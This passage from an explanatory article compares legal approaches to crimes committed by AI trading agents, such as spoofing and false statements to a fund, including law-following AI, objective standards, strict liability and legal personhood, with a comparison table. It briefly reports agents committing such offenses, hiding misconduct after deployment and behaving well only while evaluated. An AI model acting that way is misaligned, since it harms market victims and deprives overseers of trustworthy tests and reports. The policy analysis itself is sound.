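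A regulator pursuing the trading firm would mainly have to show that the agent lacked a reliable disposition to refuse to spoof, rather than that anyone wanted it to spoof. But the agent would also have to recognise an offense that depends on intent. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this, including treating an agent as knowing any information it is given while it works. That rule would settle the insider dealing puzzle, since the agent had read the takeover plan.

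Another proposal is a separate criminal code for AI agents, with offenses that omit the mental element or replace it with an objective standard. An agent would commit the code's version of deceptive business practice by making a false statement if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected harm. The trading agent had access to the firm's records, so its message to the fund would probably be an offense under this code.

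Verification is the hardest problem. O'Keefe and colleagues favour checks before deployment, partly because capable agents may hide their misconduct afterwards. But such an agent may also recognise that it is being evaluated and behave well until the evaluation ends. The UK AI Security Institute's replayed test raised the same doubt about the newer Claude models.

The proposal includes no claim that agents would obey every law perfectly, and it would keep liability after the fact as a second safeguard. It is also easier to apply to a narrow offense than to all of the law. A regulator could already require trading firms to train their agents with a spoofing detector, as Byrd did in simulation, without waiting for agents that understand the criminal code.

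### Making the agent a legal person

Legal personhood would give an AI agent duties and rights, such as the right to own property. The proposal is attractive here because, if the trading agent were a person and the firm's employee, a court could convict it of spoofing and then attribute the crime to the firm, as American law does with human employees. Personhood does not require a human body or mind, since the law in various places recognises companies, ships, rivers and deities as persons.

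Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI agents, as do Mukherjee and Chang, and Ayres and Balkin insist that responsibility belongs to the humans who use AI. An agent has no money except what a firm gives it, so the firm could leave the agent's account nearly empty and let the agent take the blame. A California committee's analysis quotes the legal scholar Michael Duffy's warning that personhood might let those who profited from AI escape liability for the harm it does.

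Personhood also raises a problem of identity. According to the forum post, which does not favour personhood, AI systems have no settled long-term self and probably cannot be punished in a meaningful way. If a thousand copies of an agent are trading and the developer replaces the model a week later, it is unclear which "person" the court should convict.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, support legal personality for AI agents, partly because agents could adapt their behaviour to the law. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead get that benefit by giving agents legal duties without rights. They acknowledge that slavery is the historical example of beings with duties but no rights, and they firmly reject it as a model. They also acknowledge that people may eventually want to give agents rights.

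A commenter on the forum post proposes punishing the model without making it a legal person. After a serious crime, nobody could use the model or closely related models for years, and the developer would have to prove that the model had become safer before anyone used it again. The developer would lose revenue, so it would have a strong reason to prevent crimes. But honest businesses would also lose products they had built on the model. If one trading firm trained its copy purely for profit and that copy committed a serious crime, every other customer could lose access to the model.

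The table compares how the proposals would work for the trading firm and its agent.

| Proposal | Whose state of mind matters | Who must prove what | Does it reward testing? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | Nobody's, under the duty of care | The regulator or victim proves a lack of reasonable care | Yes, though a bad result the firm did not fix can be used against it | Too harsh if it leads to prison |
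| Strict civil liability (Weil) | Nobody's | The victim proves that the AI caused the loss | Yes, if likely damages exceed the cost of testing | Careful developers pay too, and purely financial losses may fall outside it |
| Failure to prevent AI harm (Slabe) | Nobody's | The prosecutor proves harm and the company's role; the company proves its precautions | Yes, because tests support the defence | Courts must decide which market losses count as harm |
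| As-if-human liability (forum post) | The agent's apparent intent | The prosecutor proves what the agent was trying to do | Yes, because ignorance is no protection | Convicts people who intended nothing |
| Barred "the AI did it" defence (California, Utah) | The same person's as before | The plaintiff or state still proves every element | Hardly changes the incentive | Leaves the intent gap open |
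| Law-following AI (O'Keefe and colleagues) | The agent's, or an objective substitute | In the strictest version, the deployer shows before use that the agent follows the law | Yes, and may require it | Agents may behave well only while someone is testing them |
| Legal personhood | The agent's | The prosecutor proves the agent's guilt | Only if the firm also pays | Gives the firm someone else to blame |
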